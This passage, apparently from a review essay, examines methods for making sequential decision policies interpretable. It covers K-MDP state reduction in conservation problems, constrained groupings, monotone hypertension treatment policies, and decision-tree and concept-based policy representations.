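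K-means++ and Q-binning can still form ten groups, but only by merging states that need different treatments, and in the worst state the resulting policies lose almost everything. Other ten-state policies may not be this bad. A policy with ten groups can use at most ten actions, so it has to give some up, but dropping an action that is only slightly better than the next best loses little value. Yang and colleagues tried restricting the actions in the otter problem with K = 50. The gap was about 3.6% of the highest value when they allowed only introductions and anti-poaching, and 0.4% when they allowed three of the four actions. The same test on the mosquito problem would have shown whether ten states are too few, but they did not run it.

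### The smallest width and the smallest gap

The otter results are puzzling because reducing the model to ten states lost more (nearly 2.8%) than reducing it to five (about 1%). A model with five states also satisfies a limit of ten, so an algorithm that found the best grouping could never do worse with the higher limit.

None of the five algorithms minimises the gap. Four look for a small tolerance or bin width and k-means++ looks for a small total distance, and the modeller measures the gap only after the search ends. The binary search over bin widths can also skip groupings that would have worked. Yang and colleagues address both faults in best-action binning. Their algorithm takes the width d that the binary search returns and lists every distinct grouping with at most K groups for widths between d/2.5 and 2.5d. It then builds and solves the small model for each grouping, measures its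 gap on the original problem and keeps the grouping with the smallest gap. It stops early if a gap is zero.

For the otters with K = 50, the binary search gave a gap of 0.144, or 1.4% of the highest value. The new algorithm solved 10,569 small models and reduced the gap to 0.023, or 0.2%. Far fewer groups were enough, since the algorithm found a grouping that loses nothing for every limit from six to 13. It failed to find one at 14 because each limit has its own range of widths. Yang and colleagues fixed this by pooling the candidates from all limits. On the mosquitoes, the new algorithm reached a gap of zero with 61 groups.

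The new search improved on the binary search in 25 of 33 combinations of problem and K, and tied in the other eight. It could not have done worse, because its candidates always include the binary search's grouping. A harder test compared it with other ways of picking widths from the same range, using the same number of trials. The new ordering beat the better of evenly spread widths and the typical random draw in six of 17 cases, tied in nine and lost in two. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from measuring the gap of many groupings instead of relying on the width. This requires solving thousands of small models, which is practical when each has at most 50 states. The search also covers only the groupings that bins can produce, so nobody has shown that six is the smallest number of states for the otter problem.

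### Grouping by action alone

One extreme case, which none of these papers works through, is to group states only by their optimal action, ignoring their values. If the manager takes that action throughout each group, every original state gets its optimal action, so the gap is zero by definition. This takes at most four groups for the otters and at most 17 for the mosquitoes.

The losses reported above for best-action binning, with ten otter states or 102 mosquito states, arise only because the modeller solves the averaged model again, so they could have been avoided in the same way.

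The four otter groups are four lists of population levels, headed "introduce otters", "enforce anti-poaching" and so on. Together they are the same 819-row table, sorted by recommended action. If the lists follow a simple boundary, as the wolf ranges do, the reader can make sense of them. If the anti-poaching list mixes bays full of otters with bays that have hardly any, its members share only the recommended action, and the reader learns nothing about when to enforce. Either can happen even when K is small and the gap is zero. Ferrer-Mestres and Chades concede that groups chosen to minimise the loss may mean nothing to experts, and they later let users specify some of the groups.

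*Which States Matter?*, the 2012 study of sea otters in Washington State, considered going to this extreme. Its model had 13 states but only two optimal actions, and Nicol and Chadès called it "tempting" to keep just two states. They decided against it because they would no longer know the values of the two states and would also lose the estimates of rewards and transition probabilities. They needed those numbers because their manager could also pay for a better count of the otters, and whether a count is worth its price depends on how much reward a wrong action would lose.

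This suggests that the gap is better read as the performance lost by relying on the small model, which copying the original actions would hide. If a policy computed from the small model does almost as well as the optimal one, a person can reason from that model and still choose good actions. On this reading, the six-group result for the otters is stronger than the four-group extreme, even though both lose nothing, because Yang and colleagues solved the six-state model afresh and got back the original action in all 819 states.

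### When part of the state is hidden

In many conservation problems, managers can count a population but don't know how it will respond to their actions. They may have several rival models from experts and learn which is right as they go. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues extended K-MDPs to such problems in 2021. The state has a visible part, such as population size, and a hidden part, such as which expert's model is right. The manager holds a belief, which is a probability for each hidden possibility, and updates it after every observation.

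Beliefs vary continuously, so a table cannot list them all. Solvers describe the policy with α-vectors instead. Each α-vector gives the value, under each hidden possibility, of starting with a particular action and then following a fixed plan. The manager weights these values by the belief and follows the vector with the highest total. Suppose one of two experts is right, and the vectors are (10, 2) for managing fire and (4, 7) for nest boxes. A manager who thinks both experts equally likely to be right gets 6 from fire management and 5.5 from nest boxes. If evidence moves the belief to 0.3 for the first expert and 0.7 for the second, the totals become 4.4 and 6.1, so nest boxes are better. In a drawing of the policy, each vector is a node and each observation is an arrow.

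A K-N-MOMDP has at most K visible states and at most N vectors. Every visible state needs at least one vector of its own, so N cannot be smaller than the number of visible states. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues reduce the visible states first, using a version of best-action binning that groups states only if they have the same optimal action and value bin at every belief in a sample. They then solve the smaller problem and reduce its vectors in one of two ways. They either use an integer program to choose N vectors so that each discarded vector has a substitute that is nearly as good wherever the discarded one was best, or sort the vectors into bins and keep one from each. Optimising both reductions at once would be better in principle, but they found it too difficult.

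The first test was the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird, with two visible states (a low or a high chance of persistence) and four experts. The full solution had 11,644 vectors, but six were enough to keep at least 98% of the value without merging any visible states. The resulting six-node graph can be put into words. Under this policy, managers who start with a low chance of persistence and no idea which expert is right begin with fire and grazing management. If persistence becomes high, they carry on, and if it later drops, they put up nest boxes. If it never rises, they control feral cats, and if that fails too, they return to fire and grazing management. An earlier study had reached similar advice by simulating chosen scenarios, but its method could not give a graph of the whole policy.

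A larger version of the problem covers four species and has 81 visible states. Thinning reduced 3,861 vectors to 81, again with 98% of the value, but it can't go below 81 while every visible state stays separate. An 81-node graph is too large to be a useful summary, so a limit on K becomes necessary.

The second test, which used both limits, concerned releasing sterile mosquitoes to prevent dengue fever. The problem had 100 levels of mosquito abundance and four possible values for a population growth parameter. The reduced problem kept at least 93% of the value with eight or more visible states, but did worse with fewer. With K = 8 and N = 8, it kept 91%. Values in this problem are costs, so 91% presumably means that the expected cost rises by about a tenth. Some of the eight nodes could not be reached from the starting point, and the final graph has four.

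These percentages apply to the starting belief, in which every hidden possibility is equally likely, so they are a more lenient measure than the gap of a K-MDP, which is taken at the worst state. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues also say that the approach works only for fairly small problems with few variables. Like the K-MDP algorithms, it must start from a solution to the original problem.

*Which States Matter?* avoided that last requirement by working in the opposite direction. Its algorithm, Continuous U-Tree, starts with a single state that covers every possible population size. It simulates the population under different actions and splits a state in two where the estimated action values on either side differ by more than chance would explain, stopping when no split passes this test. For the Washington otters, this produced the 13 states, ten for small populations and three for large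 ones.

The modeller cannot set the number of states in advance, and longer simulations tend to produce more of them. The splits also vary between runs, and Nicol and Chadès attribute several narrow bands among their 13 states to this randomness. A short list of states did not guarantee a short policy either. When they allowed for miscounted otters, the policy graph had 353 nodes, and they printed only the part that arose in a ten-year simulation.

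## Why a reduced model can still be hard to read

The case for K-MDPs assumes that a model with fewer states leaves less to read, that people understand a policy better when there is less to read, and that managers are more likely to use a policy they understand. *Interpretable Solutions for Stochastic Dynamic Programming* makes this whole argument, concluding that fewer states will "likely" make solutions easier to interpret and that this may help uptake. Any of the three assumptions can be false even if the other two are true, and the algorithms for reducing a model guarantee only the small number of states.

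### A group needs a description

A manager can't interpret a node labelled "group 4" without knowing which original states belong to it. Those states are easy to specify for the wolves, because all nine groups are ranges of a single variable and eight boundaries describe them. With two variables, a group can be any patch of a chart, or several separate patches, and a picture may be the shortest description. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues use such a picture in their slides, plotting the five otter groups against abalone density and otter numbers.

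Best-action binning ignores the variables that define the states, so its groups can be hard to describe. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues write that they kept the method general and did not use the structure those variables provide. If a group includes both bays full of otters and bays with hardly any, the modeller has to list both cases to describe it.

Most groupings have no short description. If a modeller allows ten words for each of ten groups and uses a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 1,000^100, or 10^300, possible texts. There are 3 × 10^812 possible groupings of the otter states, so almost none of them has a description of that length. Groupings from real problems are far from random because neighbouring population sizes usually have similar values, which is probably why the wolf groups turned out to be ranges. But similarity between neighbours helps less when a state has many variables,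 none with a natural order.

Choosing nature reserves is a problem of this kind. Each year a planner buys some of the sites still for sale, while developers take others. *Dynamic minimum set problem for reserve design* defines a state by which sites are still available and which are already in the reserve; the rest have been developed. Each site is in one of three conditions, so seven sites give 3^7 = 2,187 states, the size of the nature-reserve problem mentioned earlier. *Interpretable Solutions for Stochastic Dynamic Programming* reports on a reserve problem with seven dimensions, probably the same one. The reduced model had far fewer states and the loss was small, but interpreting the solution "remained challenging".

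Suppose sites A and B shelter the same orchid, and only site C has a certain frog. Whether to buy A this year depends on whether B is already safe, how soon a developer might take B, and whether C is still for sale. Each of these conditions is about a particular site, so describing a group of states with the same best purchase may take a long list of combinations, which could make the reduced model hard to read.

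The length of a description also depends on the words available. The group "exactly three sites are in the reserve" contains 560 states but takes one short phrase to describe. A description that can only name individual sites needs 35 clauses, one for each possible set of three. If the sites differ in what lives there, giving the number is no longer enough, because it matters which three are in the reserve.

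When a group of states has no short description, the modeller has to list its members. The reader then gets a table of 2,187 rows that assigns each state to a group, and a second table that assigns each group an action. Together they are longer than the original policy, which was a single table of 2,187 rows.

A manager who only wants advice from a K-MDP doesn't have to read the membership table. The manager can type in the current condition of the sites, let a computer find the group, and use the small graph to see what to do and what is likely to happen next. But an auditor who wants to know whether the policy treats similar situations alike still has to find out what each group contains.

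Another approach is to write the descriptions in a richer vocabulary. In *Post-Hoc Interpretation of POMDP policies*, Laforest, Buffet and colleagues (2025) redescribe finished policies for problems in which part of the state is hidden. They use statements about knowledge, such as "the agent knows that x is true" or "the agent knows that x or y is true". The second can hold even when the agent doesn't know which one is true, and expressing that in terms of past observations could take many lines. The richer vocabulary makes the descriptions shorter, but the reader has to learn it first.

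Policies written directly in terms of the variables also have limits. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues' slides list models with many variables as an open challenge. Their limit of about ten variables is based on experience with experts, not a test. The reserve problem suggests that grouped states can become hard to interpret with as few as seven variables.

### Groups an expert would not recognise

Even a short description may be hard to interpret. "Between 613 and 742 wolves" is brief and exact, but a wolf manager may not know why those numbers matter. Reducing the number of states can also remove distinctions that experts rely on. According to *Which States Matter?*, results can lose their biological significance when a model divides a population into too few states.

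There is some evidence that a reduced model can help people. *ATA* (2025) groups the states of software agents that learn by trial and error, so that all states in a group share an action. In its user study, the grouping improved people's predictions of the agents' actions by 35.7% on average. But predicting actions is only one part of understanding a policy, and someone can do it well without knowing why an action is a good one.

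The developers of K-MDPs treat the interpretability of these models as an open question. Monash University advertises a student project, co-supervised by Chadès, that aims to "measure and improve" how interpretable K-MDPs are. The advertisement is undated but cites the 2024 preprint, so it dates from 2024 or later. It also calls small MDPs "inherently interpretable", a premise that such measurements would test.

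### Letting users draw the boundaries

In 2021, Ferrer-Mestres and Chades proposed constrained K-MDPs, which let the user choose some or all of the groups so that they are meaningful to experts. The user supplies the limit K and a list of constraints, each a set of states that must stay together. The algorithm merges each set into a single state and solves the resulting model. It then gives each merged state a unique dummy action and a unique dummy value so that no other state can join it, and runs best-action binning on the remaining states. Ferrer-Mestres and Chades accept that this method loses the performance guarantees.

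The method was tested on the wolf and otter problems. In the wolf problem, a manager tries to keep the population between 500 and 1,000 by culling between 0 and 100% of it each year, in steps of ten percentage points.

| Problem | K | Groups and their actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 3 | 0–799: no cull; 800–1,499: cull 40%; 1,500–1,999: cull 60% | 20% |
| Wolves | 4 | 0–499: no cull; 500–999: cull 20%; 1,000–1,499: cull 50%; 1,500–1,999: cull 60% | 33.4% |
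| Wolves | 5 | 0–399: no cull; 400–799: no cull; 800–1,199: cull 40%; 1,200–1,599: cull 50%; 1,600–1,999: cull 60% | 15.7% |
| Otters and abalone | 2 | Under 200 otters: introduce otters; 200 or more: enforce anti-poaching | 9.46% |
| Otters and abalone | 3 | Under 200 otters: introduce otters; 200–3,500: enforce anti-poaching; over 3,500: half enforcement, half control | 1.65% |
| Otters and abalone | 5 | Abalone density below 0.2: introduce otters if under 500, enforce anti-poaching from 500 to 3,000, control otters above 3,000; all other states (two groups): enforce anti-poaching | 25% |

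Without constraints, the wolf model with nine groups had no loss and the otter model with five groups had a loss of 1%. Adding the constraints raised the otter loss to 25%, with K still at 5. The wolf results can't be compared directly, because the unconstrained model has nine groups and the constrained ones have three to five. Part of the wolf loss may come from having fewer groups, and the paper gives no unconstrained result at those lower limits. Best-action binning may be unable to produce one, since it needs a separate group for every culling rate that is optimal in at least one state.

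In both problems, adding groups sometimes made the policy worse. Suppose the best action changes only at 800 wolves. A single boundary at 800 preserves the best policy. Three boundaries at 500, 1,000 and 1,500 put populations from 500 to 999 in one group, even though those below 800 need a different action from the rest. The position of the boundaries can therefore matter more than their number.

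The wolf results show this more clearly. With K = 5, the two lowest groups both have the action "no cull", so merging them changes no decision. This leaves four groups, divided at 800, 1,200 and 1,600, with the same gap of 15.7%. The four groups that Ferrer-Mestres and Chades tested, divided at 500, 1,000 and 1,500, had a gap more than twice as large. Yet a manager would find those boundaries easiest to recognise, because 500 and 1,000 are the limits of the target range.

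The unnecessary fifth group is a side effect of the algorithm. The problem definition requires only that the states in a constraint stay together, but the algorithm also keeps all other states out of their group. A user who says that populations from 0 to 399 belong together has not asked for a separate group for them, and would probably be glad to see them merged with 400 to 799.

The five-group otter policy seems to fail for a different reason. The constraints assign three groups to states with few abalone, leaving two for all other states, and the action in both is anti-poaching. A bay with plenty of abalone and no otters would never receive any. This probably accounts for much of the 25% loss, because the three-group policy introduces otters whenever there are fewer than 200 and loses only 1.65%. The gap measures the loss in the worst state, so a manager who starts with few abalone and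 no otters, the usual starting point in this problem, may lose much less than 25%, since either policy would introduce otters at once.

A modeller who adds a boundary can be sure that the best available policy won't get worse only if all the existing boundaries stay in place, because both halves of the split group could then keep the old action. The three-group otter policy keeps the two-group policy's boundary and adds one at 3,500 otters, and the gap fell from 9.46% to 1.65%. No other grouping in the table keeps all the boundaries of one with fewer groups. Even when the existing boundaries are kept, solving the averaged model again can select a poor action.

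The three-group policy best supports letting users choose. It mentions only otter numbers, fits in one sentence and loses only slightly more value than the five groups the computer chose freely. Readers also learn from it that abalone density hardly affects what the manager should do. However, Ferrer-Mestres and Chades describe the constraints as user preferences without naming any manager who supplied them. In five of the six tests, the constraints covered every state, so the computer chose only the actions. They call the losses small, which is fair for 1.65% but understates a loss of a third of the value.

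### Rules that match clinical intuition

A modeller can also keep the states unchanged and restrict how the actions vary between them. Garcia, Steimle and colleagues (2021) do this for high blood pressure in *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning*. They built MDPs for ten years of treatment from nationally representative US data and found that optimal policies could look unintuitive for individual patients. A monotone policy avoids one kind of surprise by ranking patients by health and treatments by strength, and never giving a sicker patient a weaker treatment. A class-ordered version applies the same rule to broad classes of patients and treatments, which leaves more freedom within each class.

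Garcia and colleagues call the value lost through such a restriction the price of interpretability. They prove that this price is never higher for the class-ordered version than for the strict one, since the class-ordered version forbids less.

They also show that the best restricted policy depends on which states patients start in. In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best from every starting state, but a restriction can force a compromise between states. Suppose two types of patient, A and B, must receive the same drug. Type B patients lose one unit of health on the first drug, and type A patients lose two units on the second. If a clinic has equal numbers of each type, patients lose an average of 0.5 units on the first drug and 1 on the second, so the first is better. If 80% of patients are type B, the averages are 0.8 and 0.4, so the second is better.

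The same compromise arises in every K-MDP group whose states have different best actions. Minimising the gap takes only the worst state into account, which here always favours the first drug. A hospital whose patients are mostly type B might reasonably choose differently. A restricted policy that suits one region's patients may be a poor choice in another, even if it is easy to read.

### Why managers leave policies unused

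The last premise is that managers will use what they understand. Some people who build planning models report that their work goes unused because it is poorly understood. *Enhancing explainability of stochastic programming solutions via scenario and recourse reduction* concerns stochastic programming, a family of methods for planning under uncertainty in which later decisions usually depend on how chance events have turned out. It states that industry makes little use of these methods, often because users find the solutions hard to understand and so don't trust them. Ferrer-Mestres and Chades likewise describe difficulty of understanding as a known barrier in conservation, citing a 2015 paper by Tulloch and co-workers whose title is about mapping threats to wildlife.

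Goerigk and Hartisch (2022), in *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models*, agree that solving a problem is often one of the smaller difficulties in putting a solution into practice. They describe users who see the software as a black box and who complain that it may produce a completely different solution when circumstances change. The second complaint has little to do with length. A manager who fully understands this year's three-line policy may still refuse to reorganise the work around it if next year's could be entirely different.

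Reducing the number of states doesn't fix this and could make it worse. In the earlier example of three states, a bin width of 1 gave the groups {0.2, 0.9} and {1.1}. If a new survey raises the middle value from 0.9 to 1.05, that state crosses the bin edge and joins the other group. The manager then gets a redrawn graph, even though the best action may be the same in every state. Constrained K-MDPs avoid this problem because users choose fixed group boundaries, an advantage that Ferrer-Mestres and Chades don't mention.

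A manager may also understand a policy but have good reason to reject its objective. Schapaugh and Tyre (2013), in *Maximizing a new quantity in sequential reserve selection*, point out that conservation planning aims to make species persist, yet most methods rank sites by which species have been recorded there. A site with ten species that are all about to die out can then outrank a site with six secure species.

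People could also become less willing to use the otter policy once they understand it. "Introduce otters whenever there are fewer than 200" is clear to everyone, including people who care mainly about abalone and know that otters eat them. A shorter policy makes the trade-off built into the reward easier to see. People may therefore use a policy less when they understand it better, which is good if the objective is wrong.

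Distrust of the model is another possible cause. The advice about when to introduce otters depended on how the model assumed otters hunt, and a shorter list of actions doesn't help a manager who doubts that assumption.

One argument for readable policies is that managers have to understand a policy before they can find these faults. A manager who sees that the policy neglects abalone can tell the modeller, who can change the reward and solve the problem again. This benefit is plausible, but it comes from correcting the model, and it may take several rounds before anyone follows the advice. Researchers could measure the effect of readability alone by giving some managers the full table and others a reduced policy with the same actions, then recording who follows the advice and why the rest decline. The claims about uptake described here do not come from such a comparison.

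### Size, length, meaning and faithfulness

A modeller who calls a policy "more interpretable" may mean any of four things, and each needs its own check.

The number of states is the number of groups in the reduced model. It is the only one of the four that K limits.

The length of the description is the number of conditions someone must read to place every original state in its group and find its action. The modeller has to fix the vocabulary before counting, because otherwise an invented word could make any group look simple.

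A reduced model is meaningful to readers if they can connect its groups of states with what they already know and reason from them. This varies between readers. For example, a boundary at 500 wolves may be familiar to a wildlife agency but arbitrary to a farmer. Finding out whether the groups are meaningful requires tests with people, because no calculation on the MDP can establish it.

Faithfulness is how closely the reduced model matches the original problem and its solution. The gap measures how much value is lost. A modeller can also count the states in which the reduced policy gives the same action as the original policy, or compare the next group the reduced model predicts with the group actually reached.

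| Reduced policy | Groups | Length of description | Meaning to the reader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves, groups chosen by computer | 9 | 8 boundaries | Not tested | 0% |
| Wolves, divided at 500, 1,000 and 1,500 | 4 | 3 boundaries | Matches the target range; not tested | 33.4% |
| Otters, divided at 200 and 3,500 otters | 3 | 2 boundaries | Uses only otter numbers; not tested | 1.65% |
| Reserves with seven dimensions | Far fewer than the original | No short description reported | Hard to interpret, according to the modellers | Small |

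The measures of faithfulness can also give conflicting results. A policy that prescribes the original action in 818 of the 819 otter states matches the original in 99.9% of them, but the gap may still be large if the remaining state is a bay with no otters and the policy never introduces any. A policy can also differ from the original in hundreds of states and lose nothing, if the actions it substitutes are equally good. An auditor who wants to know whether the summary describes the policy in force should count matching actions, while a manager deciding whether to follow the summary needs the gap.

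## Describing groups of states with rules and decision trees

A decision tree allows only groups of states that a few tests on the state variables can pick out. The reader answers questions such as "are there at most 200 otters?" until they reach a leaf, which gives an action. Each leaf is an abstract state, and the answers leading to it are its description. With the K-MDP algorithms, the modeller has to describe the groups after they are formed.

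### Straight and diagonal boundaries

Suppose otter numbers and abalone density each have ten levels, which makes 100 states, and a policy introduces otters at otter levels 1 to 3. At higher otter levels, the policy enforces anti-poaching measures if abalone density is at level 6 or below and controls otters if abalone density is above level 6. A decision tree can describe this policy with two tests, one on otter numbers and one on abalone density, and it would still need only two if each variable had a thousand levels.

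If the manager should instead control otters whenever the otter level exceeds the abalone level, and enforce anti-poaching otherwise, the boundary on the chart becomes diagonal. Each test compares one variable with one number, so every leaf covers a rectangle. A rectangle that contains the states (3, 3) and (7, 7) also contains the state with otters at 7 and abalone at 3, which needs a different action. The ten states with equal levels therefore need ten separate leaves. By the same argument, the nine states where otters are exactly one level ahead need nine more. The smallest exact tree has 19 leaves and 18 tests. With 20 levels per variable instead of ten, it has 38 tests.

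One test is enough if the modeller thinks to add the difference between the two levels as a new variable. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) describes a method that instead allows boundaries in any direction. It places reference points among the states, assigns each state to its nearest point, and gives each resulting region its own linear formula for the action. Two points placed symmetrically about the diagonal would reproduce the boundary above. On two small control tasks, these policies did about as well as the neural networks they copied. However, the only way to find a state's region is to compare its distances to the points, and Deproost and colleagues concede that a more informative explanation would have to describe each region itself.

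The modeller can also accept some errors. The best single tests for the diagonal policy, such as "is the otter level above 5?", each give the wrong action in 25 of the 100 states.

### Fitting a tree or searching for one

One way to obtain a tree is to solve the problem without restrictions and then fit a tree to the solution. Another is to search directly for the best policy that a small tree can express. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) compares the two. It uses VIPER for the first, a 2018 method that trains a tree to imitate an expert policy, concentrating on critical states.

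An iterative bounding MDP makes building the tree part of the decision problem. It adds a lower and an upper bound for every variable to the original state, and adds actions that compare a variable with a number. Suppose all variables run from 0 to 1 and the true otter level is 0.3. The bounds on otters start at 0 and 1. Comparing the level with 0.5 tightens them to 0 and 0.5, and then comparing it with 0.25 tightens them to 0.25 and 0.5. The manager then takes a real action, such as enforcing anti-poaching rules, and the bounds return to 0 and 1 for the next decision.

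The policy may use only the bounds, not the true state, so the same bounds always lead to the same next comparison or action. Following both answers to each comparison therefore writes the policy out as a tree. A small penalty for each comparison favours trees that reach an action after fewer comparisons on average. The modeller can limit the tree's depth by forbidding further comparisons after a set number.

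Resetting the bounds after every real action makes it harder to learn by trial and error, because the policy then receives the same wide bounds whether the action turned out well or badly. Topin and colleagues therefore use a second value estimate during training, one that uses the true state. The finished policy doesn't need this estimate, so the tree is exactly the policy that training produced. They call the whole procedure CUSTARD.

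They tested both approaches on two invented problems, among others. In the first, a worker makes a product from parts that require other parts, and the best possible score is −4. In the second, a driver travels 50 units along a road with three lanes. One lane gives 10% fewer points per unit but has no potholes, and each pothole in the other two lowers the score by 5. The maximum score is 50. The table gives averages over 50 trials, with the underlying learning or planning method in brackets.

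| Method | Parts: score | Parts: tree depth | Road: score | Road: tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER (DQN) | −4.00 | 5.7 | 46.30 | 6.0 |
| VIPER (backward induction) | −4.00 | 6.0 | 46.31 | 9.2 |
| CUSTARD (DQN) | −4.08 | 4.3 | 46.92 | 5.4 |
| CUSTARD (PPO) | −4.04 | 4.2 | 45.39 | 1.0 |
| CUSTARD (MFEC) | −4.00 | 3.9 | 49.18 | 9.7 |

On the parts problem, the direct search found equally good policies with shallower trees. A worker can often make the parts in several equally good orders. The unrestricted solution chooses among them without regard to simplicity, so a tree that imitates it needs extra tests to reproduce those choices.

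In the road problem, a shallow tree can't copy the expert because it can't record where all the potholes are. It should mostly stay in the safe lane, since staying there throughout requires no tests and scores about 45. When Topin and colleagues limited the depth, their method produced trees that did this, while VIPER's trees, trained to imitate an expert that weaves between the other lanes, hit the potholes. Even without a depth limit, VIPER's trees scored little more than a point above staying in the safe lane.

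The direct search always produces a tree, but it may not find the best one. In the PPO row, for example, the learner scored little more than it would have by taking the safe lane. The scores are also averages from the usual starting states, so they don't show the gap.

Finding the best restricted policy is hard because states in the same leaf must share an action. In an ordinary MDP, a computer can improve the action in one state without changing the actions in other states. *Interpretable Policies for Dynamic Product Recommendations* (Petrik and Luss, 2016) proves that finding the best policy is NP-hard when the modeller has fixed in advance which states share an action. A search for the best decision tree also has to choose those groups.

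They also show that the best policy of this kind may be random. Suppose a single leaf covers two states. In state 1, action a earns 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action b earns 1 and leads back to state 1. The wrong action earns nothing and leaves the state unchanged. With γ = 0.9, a manager who can tell the states apart earns a discounted total of 10. Always taking a earns at most 1, because the manager then gets stuck in state 2. Choosing between a and b by coin toss at every step earns 0.5 per step on average, or a discounted total of 5. Few managers would accept advice to toss a coin, so most methods consider only policies with a fixed action per leaf, even though these may earn less.

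### Treatments that may only intensify

A decision tree over a single ordered variable is a list of thresholds, and under a monotone policy the action gets stronger at each successive threshold. In *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning*, Garcia and colleagues order the health conditions of living patients from "healthy" through past heart attacks and strokes to a history of both. They also order 196 combinations of blood-pressure drugs by how much each should reduce risk.

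An integer program finds the best monotone policy exactly. Each pair of state and action has a variable that is 1 if the policy takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise. Constraints ensure that the action in each state is at least as strong as the action in the next healthier state. The class-ordered version applies these constraints only between groups, such as "one drug" and "two drugs".

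For a 45-year-old non-smoker with moderately raised blood pressure, the unrestricted optimal policy prescribes one drug while the patient is healthy and stops it after a heart attack or stroke. Most of the drug's benefit comes from preventing the first event, and afterwards the remaining benefit is usually smaller than the harm from side effects. The monotone policy keeps the patient on the drug. This loses less than 0.0001 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), the model's outcome measure, which weights each year of life by the patient's health.

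The price of interpretability is this loss, averaged over the states in which patients start:

price = Σ α(s) V*(s) − max over π [ Σ α(s) V^π(s) ],

where α(s) is the share of patients who start in state s and π ranges over the policies that obey the rule. For a population representing 66.5 million American adults, it was 15.55 QALYs per 100,000 patients for monotone policies and 15.38 for class-ordered ones. The first figure is equivalent to about 80 minutes of healthy life per patient. The difference between the two is statistically significant but amounts to less than a minute. Current clinical guidelines lose 3,262 QALYs per 100,000 by the same measure, or about 12 days per patient, though the model that produced this figure is the one the other policies were optimised for.

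The loss from using monotone policies is small partly because all the patients start healthy, so few soon reach the states where the optimal policy looks odd. When Garcia and colleagues spread the starting weight evenly over the states, the loss rose from 18.33 to 129.13. (The base figure is 18.33 rather than 15.55 because these tests left out 13 million people whose calculations took more than an hour in at least one scenario.) Ranking the drugs by their effect on diastolic pressure, which the risk calculator ignores, also raised the loss, to 71.49.

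Surprisingly, reversing the order of the health conditions lowered the price slightly, to 18.19. Requiring that sicker patients never get stronger treatment therefore reduces the policy's value no more than requiring that they never get weaker treatment. This is probably because the best monotone policies usually prescribe the same treatment in every health condition within a given year, which satisfies both rules. The low price therefore mostly shows that varying treatment with health condition adds little value in this model, and is weaker evidence of how well doctors' intuition matches the optimal policy.

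Computing monotone policies without an integer program is also difficult. A natural shortcut is to visit the states one at a time and pick the best action that earlier choices still allow. Lee, Gong and Garcia show in *Modified Monotone Policy Iteration for Interpretable Policies in Markov Decision Processes* that this method can run forever. In their example, the healthier of two states needs the stronger action and the sicker one needs the weaker action. The state visited first restricts the other to the same action, so the policy flips back and forth if the order alternates. Their modified version always stops, and with a random order of states it came within about 5% of the optimum on average.

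### Inside the nodes of a controller

When part of the state is hidden, a good policy may have to use information from earlier steps. A finite-state controller gives the policy a small memory, drawn as a few nodes with arrows between them. Each node contains a table with an action for every possible observation, and another table determines when to move to a different node, so the controller can be hard to read even when the drawing is simple. In *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues replace both kinds of table with decision trees.

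The first example is a mouse in a maze that sees only which directions are open, so several cells look alike. The controller has two nodes and 18 table rows. In the first node, the mouse goes up to the top passage and then left, until it reaches a corner or the middle junction. In the second, it goes to the middle junction if it isn't there already, then down to the cheese. With the same view, the mouse may go up in one node and down in the other. The decision trees never test whether the way up is open, so a reader can see at once that this observation is irrelevant, which isn't obvious from the tables.

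Trees this short are also easy to check, and a reader can find a mistake in this example within a few minutes. The mouse starts in a vertical corridor, and the printed tree moves it to the second node as soon as it sees one, which would send it down immediately. In the accompanying text, the mouse goes up first, so either the figure or the text must be wrong.

A program builds each tree by repeatedly picking the test that best separates the actions, until every leaf has only one, so the trees reproduce the controller's behaviour exactly. On problems where the goal is to reach a target with certainty, Azeem and colleagues found that the tables for moving between the controller's nodes had 13.5 times as many rows as the corresponding trees had nodes. For choosing actions, the ratio was 1.7. On a second set of problems, the ratios were 5.54 and 1.66. These comparisons mix units, since a table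 row lists every variable while a tree node contains one test or one result. The larger savings come from tables that depend on both the current and the next observation, where many rows repeat the same outcome.

A short description of the rules can still leave the behaviour unclear. In one case, a rover with limited fuel crosses a six-by-six grid, and its controller has 50 rows for actions and 555 for moving between nodes. Azeem and colleagues could read sentences such as "first move south" from the trees, but had to work out for themselves that the rover goes in circles until it reaches a second fuel station. They say that the rules alone were not an intuitive explanation.

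In their heart-disease example, the tree begins with an electrocardiogram, followed by further tests or medication, and recommends an invasive procedure only after a positive stress test. Later nodes give probabilities, such as 57% for widening the artery and 43% for medication. Azeem and colleagues suggest treating the higher number as a hint about the better treatment. That seems to read too much into the probabilities, because the random choices arise where the solver stopped exploring the problem. The trees are more useful here for showing a doctor which parts of the policy to disregard.

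### Choosing concepts before choosing actions

The variables in a model are often poorly suited to a decision tree, especially when the state is an image. A modeller can instead describe states with yes-or-no concepts, such as "the door is open", and let the policy use only those. States that match on every chosen concept form one group, so choosing concepts is a form of state abstraction. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) automate this choice in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, using a list of candidate concepts that people or a language model supply.

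The paper's small example has four states in a loop, with a reward of 1 for each step that begins in state 1 or 3. The manager can stay or move in either direction. A discount factor of γ = 0.9 reproduces the paper's figures. The concept "even number" allows the optimal policy, which stays in odd states and moves from even ones, for an average value of 9.5. The concept "multiple of three" groups states 1, 2 and 4 together. The best action they can share is to keep moving until state 3, which needlessly leaves state 1 and lowers the average to 9.1.

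Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection, measures the distance between two states as the largest difference in any action's value. It then picks at most k concepts so that the states they don't separate are as close as possible. Abel and colleagues' bound on the lost value applies, with ε as the largest distance within any group, but it is again too loose to help. For "multiple of three", ε is 1.9 and the bound is 380, although no value in the example exceeds 10.

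Raman and colleagues also prove that the algorithm finds the concepts with the smallest possible ε, but the proof doesn't cover the version they tested. The proof relies on a constraint that separates the most distant pairs first, which they dropped because they considered it too pessimistic. The tested version also requires the concepts to separate most pairs of states that need different actions, while the proof assumes no such requirement.

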